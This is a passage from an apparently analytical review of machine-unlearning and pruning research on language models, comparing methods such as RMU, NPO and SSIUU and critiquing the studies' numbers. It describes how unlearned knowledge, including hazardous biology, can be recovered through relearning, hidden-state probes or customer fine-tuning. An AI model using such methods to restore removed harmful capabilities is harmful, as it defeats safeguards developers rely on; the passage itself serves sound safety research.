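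LACUNA doesn't settle whether pruning erases a capability or only blocks it, because none of these methods deletes weights. The oracle's results give some reason to hope that deleting the right weights would have a lasting effect, but the other scores suggest that those weights are hard to find. Boglioni and colleagues also planted records in whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised them about equally well. That version would be a fair test for neuron pruning, which can't pick out weights scattered at random.

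### Neurons that suppress an answer

Training can also hide knowledge by adding a component that counteracts it. Suppose one neuron adds 5 points to the right answer's score. Unlearning could reduce that contribution to zero, or it could leave the neuron unchanged and train a second one to subtract 6 points. The model stops giving the answer in both cases, but if later training weakens the second neuron, the answer comes back.

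Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for such neurons with activation multiplied by gradient, the score that the T5 study used for pruning. If $A_{i,k}$ is the score of neuron $i$ at token $k$, with primes for the model after unlearning, they measured

$$D_i^+ = \overline{\max_k A_{i,k} - \max_k A'_{i,k}}, \qquad D_i^- = \overline{\min_k A_{i,k} - \min_k A'_{i,k}}$$

where the bar is an average over the forgotten facts. $D_i^+$ is the support for the right answer that the neuron has lost, and $D_i^-$ is the opposition it has gained. For most of the unlearning methods they tried, the gain in opposition was larger than the loss of support. The new opposition appeared mainly in the parts of the attention blocks that determine which earlier tokens the model uses.

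Their own method, SSIUU, adds a penalty that discourages new opposition during unlearning. They compared it with six other methods on facts about celebrities, using questions with three possible answers. They tested only on questions that the unlearned model got wrong, so every method started at 0 percent. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B after retraining on a tenth of these facts (tested on the rest) and after training on 1,000 unrelated instructions.

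| Method | After retraining on a tenth of the facts | After unrelated training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 33.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% |

Guessing would score 33 percent, so retraining could raise a score from 0 to 33 just by shuffling the answers. By that standard, the first three methods left behind knowledge that retraining on other facts restored, but unrelated training did not clearly restore anything in this model. The differences between methods are also rough. Several percentages are exact nineteenths, which suggests test sets of only about 20 questions, and each figure is based on the highest score reached during retraining.

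The results for invented authors are stronger. Yang, Kim and colleagues measured how closely the model's answers matched the right ones, on a scale where answers to the wrong questions score about 20. After RMU, the score was 14. Retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised the score on the rest to 88, close to the original 90. Learning the style of the answers can't explain a rise that large. With SSIUU, the score rose only from 18 to 32.

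This gives some support to Pochinkov and Schoots's expectation. Pruning without retraining cannot train a new neuron to oppose an answer, so it avoids this way of hiding knowledge. But it can still block an ability by deleting something the ability needs while leaving the knowledge in place, as seems to have happened with harmful answers.

### Reading knowledge from hidden states

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested unlearned models with probes that write full answers. For each layer, they trained a new output matrix on 80 percent of the material the model was meant to forget and tested it on the remaining 20 percent. In one example, a model unlearned with NPO gave the year of a party as 2004, while a probe four layers from the end gave the correct year, 2005. Across tests on invented authors, news articles and hazardous biology, the probes generally recovered more than the models' own answers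 contained. They also recovered much more from models unlearned with RMU than simple probes that only choose between answers, which had made RMU look robust.

The probes may learn some of the answers during their own training rather than recover them from the model. An output matrix for Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights, enough to learn a good deal. The test on invented authors has 20 questions for each author, so the training questions may reveal facts that help with the test questions. Training the same probe on a model that had never seen those authors would measure this effect.

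Reisizadeh and colleagues also ran relearning tests. The table shows how closely models reproduced news articles before and after brief training on a small part of the forgotten material. The original model scored 56.3. PARS, their own method, trains the model against probes so that the probes can recover less from it. SAM is an earlier method designed to resist relearning.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
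|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

Two of the models recited the articles better after retraining than the original had. Recovered memory can't account for that, so they must have learned something from the retraining, either the articles or the habit of reciting. The other models probably learned something too, and without a control nobody can tell how much of NPO's 41.5 came from what the model had retained before retraining. PARS resisted relearning best, but the scores in the table give a 35 percent improvement over SAM, not the 61 percent reported in the paper's text.

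*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) provides the most useful control in this literature, though in a much smaller experiment. Rupa and Andy trained a four-layer model to memorise nine secret sentences, then trained it to imitate a second model that had never seen them. By the end, the first model had almost no chance of reciting a secret and predicted other text as well as the second did. A probe still identified the memorised text 92 percent of the time in the first model, compared with at most 66 percent in the second, so the imitation training had not removed all of the original memory.

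They also tested a version with a single secret, and traced the recitation to one of the model's 32 attention heads. Changing only that head reduced the chance of recitation from certainty to about 1 in 8,000, while the probe's accuracy stayed at 100 percent. This is the closest of their tests to pruning, but with only one secret the probe may just have detected the words in the input.

Another of their results shows why a successful probe doesn't mean that the model could recite the text again. They removed the direction that the probe was reading in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small pretrained model. The probe's advantage fell from 0.64 to 0.16, yet the model recited the memorised text almost as well as before. The probe therefore mostly detects something other than what the model uses to recite. The probe also had more than half as much average advantage on an untrained copy of Pythia,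 which can't have memorised anything, as on the trained one.

Peleg and colleagues test for knowledge of a subject without training a probe. They take a model's hidden state for a question about the subject, such as Harry Potter, and subtract its hidden state for the same question with the names removed. If the model contains knowledge of the subject, the differences for many questions should point in similar directions. This measure separated real subjects from invented authors in all ten models they tried. Part of the contrast may come from the choice of questions, though, because the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world while those about invented authors cover several unrelated people. After unlearning, models with more scattered differences tended to produce less of the unlearned information when the prompt included related examples. The correlation was −0.51 over about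 45 models, which is too weak to certify that the information is gone from any single model.

### Served models and released weights

When a developer runs the model on its own computers, users normally can't change the weights or read the hidden states, so they can't restore an ability that only retraining would bring back. Pruning can add protection in this case because its effect on harmful answers doesn't depend only on refusals. The developer can also keep the unpruned model for staff who need it. But a filter or a change to the activations can block a skill too, and is easier to adjust when it blocks too much. Pruning is most useful as a second layer of protection, for prompts that get past these methods.

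That protection weakens if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, as many now do. A customer's training could accidentally restore the removed skill, as in a relearning test. The developer would have to screen the training data and test for the skill after each customer's training, because results from the original pruned model are weak evidence about the version the customer uses.

Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain them, and the retraining results for harmful answers suggest that pruning would then be a small obstacle. It still prevents casual use and may leave the recovered answers somewhat worse. A developer who needs stronger protection could confine the capability to particular weights during the original training and delete them before release, an approach Shilov and colleagues tested in small models. No method can make recovering a skill take more training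 than teaching it to a similar model that never had it. No one has yet measured how close pruning comes to that limit for skills such as programming.
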